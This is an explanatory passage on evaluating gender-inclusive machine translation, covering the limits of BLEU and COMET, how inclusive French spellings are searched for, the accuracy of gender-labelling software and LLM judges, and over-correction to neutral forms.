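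COMET has the opposite weakness. "Un ingénieur travaille dans cette usine" means almost the same as the feminine sentence, so COMET, which measures meaning, may give the two nearly the same score. COMET may also undervalue neutral wording. *An LLM-as-a-judge Approach for Scalable Gender-Neutral Translation Evaluation* (Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Zaranis and colleagues as evidence that neural measures systematically penalise neutral translations. If so, an instruction that produces more neutral wording can lower COMET scores without making the translations worse.

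### One translation, three references

The 310 ambiguous sentences distort the scores in another way, because each has three French references and no single translation can match them all. A neutral rewording may match none of them.

Jourdan and colleagues' scores by type of sentence show how much this matters. With the plain request, the male advantage over female versions averages 4.79 BLEU points in ambiguous sentences, 2.53 in those with a nearby clue and 1.18 in those with a distant one. Weighted by the number of sentences,

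(310 × 4.79 + 310 × 2.53 + 186 × 1.18) / 806 ≈ 3.1,

which is the overall gap between male and female versions. About 60% of it comes from the ambiguous sentences, where the masculine contradicts nothing in the source. That part of the gap is evidence of a masculine default, but it doesn't show that the models misread anything.

The ambiguous sentences also make a lower score hard to interpret. If an instruction leads a model to write "un.e ingénieur.e" where the English gives no gender, many users would call that an improvement, but it lowers the scores against the male and female references. Jourdan and colleagues break their scores down by type of sentence only for the plain request, so readers can't tell from the table of prompts how much of each drop comes from such translations.

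For ambiguous sentences, a fairer method would compare the output with all three references, score quality by the best match, and separately count how often the model chose each gender. Sentences with a clue could keep a single reference.

### Which spellings counted as inclusive?

Jourdan and colleagues counted inclusive French by searching the translations for "iel", "lea", "un.e" and "ce.tte", with or without a capital, and for eight noun endings such as "ien.ne" and "eur.rice". Every dotted form on their published list has a full stop, but the linguistic instruction shows the models a raised dot, as in "un·e", "ce·tte" and "étudiant·e". If a model copied those spellings exactly, the search would miss them. Only "iel" and "lea" are spelled the same way in the instruction and on the list.

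The team's dictionary of alternative spellings might fill this gap, but the paper doesn't state whether they used it for these counts. It also introduces the list with "such as", so the list may not include every form. If they counted only full stops, the true totals could be higher, especially under the two instructions that recommend the raised dot.

The list misses some inclusive forms even when they are written with full stops. None of its endings fits "avocat.e" (lawyer) or "enseignant.e" (teacher), although both jobs are in the dataset. The search usually still finds an inclusive form in the article, such as "un.e" in "un.e avocat.e". But in "l'avocat.e est arrivé.e" (the lawyer has arrived), the article is shortened to "l'", so the search would find no inclusive form even though the sentence is fully inclusive.

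False positives seem less likely. The letters "iel" also occur in "industriel" and "logiciel" (software), so a search that matched them inside longer words would have wrongly counted many ordinary sentences as inclusive. Two models had a baseline count of zero, which suggests that the search matched "iel" only as a whole word.

The same mismatch could affect BLEU, whose references use full stops, and the look-up of occupation nouns. But it can't explain the pronoun results, because "iel" has no dot and the models still mostly translated singular "they" as "ils". Converting every raised dot, hyphen, slash and bracket inside a word to one symbol before searching would resolve the doubt about the other results without new translations.

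### How well does software label gender?

Many of the results from other languages depend on software that identifies gender in a translation. Manna, Rescigno and Vanmassenhove (*4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies*, EAMT, 2026) tested the WinoMT pipeline, which finds the translated occupation and labels its gender. They had Llama 2 and TowerInstruct translate 500 WinoMT sentences into Italian, and a linguist labelled each occupation as masculine, feminine or unknown. The "unknown" label was mainly for nouns with one form for men and women, such as "l'assistente" (the assistant).

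They also gave the task to Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, with and without examples of each label. The F1 scores are for the "unknown" label alone:

| Method | Accuracy, Llama 2 output | Accuracy, TowerInstruct output | F1 for "unknown", Llama 2 output | F1 for "unknown", TowerInstruct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoMT pipeline | 92% | 88% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B, no examples | 90% | 91% | 0.40 | 0.45 |
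| Qwen3-8B, with examples | 92% | 92% | 0.50 | 0.57 |

Overall accuracy is similar, but the errors differ. The pipeline writes "unknown" too often because it also does this when it fails to find or analyse the right word. WinoMT counts an unknown gender as wrong, so these failures can make a translation model look less accurate than it is.

Qwen3-8B tends to assign a gender where the Italian shows none. The linguist labelled about 60 of the nouns in Llama 2's translations as unknown, and without examples in its prompt, Qwen3-8B labelled about 44 of those as masculine or feminine. Its reasoning was also unreliable. For one sentence, its reasoning treated the "l'" in "l'assistente" as short for the feminine "la", though it can equally stand for a masculine article. Manna, Rescigno and Vanmassenhove found that adding examples corrected some labels and made others wrong.

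A comparison between two prompts can still be valid with an error rate of about 10% if the errors affect both prompts equally. They are unlikely to do so when one prompt tells the model to avoid gender, because that instruction encourages gender-neutral nouns, which both methods label least accurately. For example, if a prompt makes a model write "l'insegnante" (the teacher) instead of "il professore", the WinoMT rules would count the change as an error if the source said "he", and Qwen3-8B might label the new noun feminine.

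### Language models as judges of neutral translation

How well a language model judges whole sentences depends heavily on how researchers ask for the judgement. Piergentili and colleagues had five models judge professional translations from mGeNTE, the test that balances gendered and neutral sources. Given an English sentence and its Italian translation, GPT-4o recognised 11% of the neutral translations as neutral when it had to give only a verdict, and 87% when it first had to list every phrase about a person and the gender of each.

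With this listing step, GPT-4o correctly classified translations as gendered or neutral in 90.7% of cases in Italian, 91.8% in German and 95.1% in Spanish. It did worse when it also had to decide whether a gendered translation fitted the English source, with accuracy falling to 77.4% in Italian. A model that judges the Italian text well on its own may therefore still be weak at checking it against the English.

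The professional translations in that test were also cleaner than the output of most models. Piergentili and colleagues ran a second test on 1,080 Italian translations by GPT-4, of which human judges had found 740 fully neutral. The best version of the GPT-4o judge recognised 93.8% of those 740, but only 81.2% of the translations it called neutral really were. It would therefore have reported a neutral share of

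740 × 0.938 / 0.812 / 1,080 ≈ 79%,

when the true share was 69%. That error is larger than some of the differences between prompts that researchers want to measure.

A newer judge with reasoning did no better overall in German. Di Natale and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model GPT-5.1 with a human evaluator on 544 translations, and each disagreed with the human on 12.0%:

| Human label for the sentence | Number | Error rate, GPT-4.1 | Error rate, GPT-5.1 |
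|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | 294 | 2.7% | 3.7% |
| Masculine and feminine together | 119 | 2.5% | 5.8% |
| One gender only | 107 | 29.9% | 26.1% |
| Incoherent | 24 | 91.3% | 78.2% |

The incoherent sentences mix conventions, as in "die Kandidat:in". The last row is imprecise because there are few of these sentences, but both judges clearly missed most of them. Such mixtures are common when a model attempts unfamiliar forms. FairTranslate's count has a similar weakness, because a translation needs only one inclusive form to count as a success.

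A second judge would not have helped much, because the two judge models made mostly the same errors. Some of these errors are also open to dispute. According to Di Natale and colleagues, most of the judges' errors involve compounds such as "Bürgerservice", which the human evaluator labelled under a strict rule.

### Neutralising people whose gender is stated

Over-correction occurs when a prompt removes or replaces a gender that the source states. If the source mentions a dietitian and "her patients", the dietitian is a woman, so "lea diététicien.ne" is wrong, though it would suit a dietitian with "their patients". To prevent this, Jourdan and colleagues added the line about the ordinary masculine and feminine to the linguistic instruction. They found few or no inclusive occupation nouns in any version of the sentences, which suggests that the line worked for nouns. But they counted inclusive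 pronouns and articles only in the inclusive versions, so the published results don't show how often a model wrote "iel" or "un·e" for a person called "he" or "she".

Over-correction might explain the large loss in Llama3.3-70B. The moral instruction sets no limit on neutral language. If the model responded with forms such as "un·e ingénieur·e" for everyone, its female and male scores would fall sharply, and by more than its inclusive score. The scores followed this pattern. Jourdan and colleagues found no inclusive occupation nouns in this model's translations, but a search for full stops would miss nouns written with a raised dot. The loss nearly disappeared with the combined instruction, which includes the line about the ordinary forms.

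This is a conjecture, and the 310 ambiguous sentences complicate it because neutral French would be acceptable for them. The model might also have added comments or alternative versions, although extra text should have lowered the inclusive score about as much as the others. Reading a sample of the translations would probably show which explanation is right.

Some evaluation methods can't detect over-correction. Piergentili and colleagues let their judge choose between "neutral", "correctly gendered" and "wrongly gendered", with no label for a translation that is unnecessarily neutral. They argue that a neutral translation, by definition, can't be wrong because it only leaves gender out. They make an exception for sentences whose meaning depends on gender, such as one about men's higher rate of heart attacks, and estimate that these make up less than 3% of their test.

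Their argument is reasonable for rewordings, since calling a female nurse "le personnel soignant" loses information but states nothing false. It is much weaker for new forms such as "iel". Many readers would take "iel" to mean that the nurse is non-binary, which contradicts "she" as plainly as "il" does. A test should therefore count needless rewordings and wrongly applied inclusive forms separately, and treat the wrongly applied forms as gender errors.

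FairTranslate has the sentences for such a test. Each of its 496 base sentences with a clue exists in three versions, so a scorer could give credit only when the model gets all three right, with the masculine for "he", the feminine for "she", and an inclusive or neutral form for "they". A model that wrote inclusive French everywhere would score 100% under the present count but zero under this stricter rule, the same as a model that always used the masculine.
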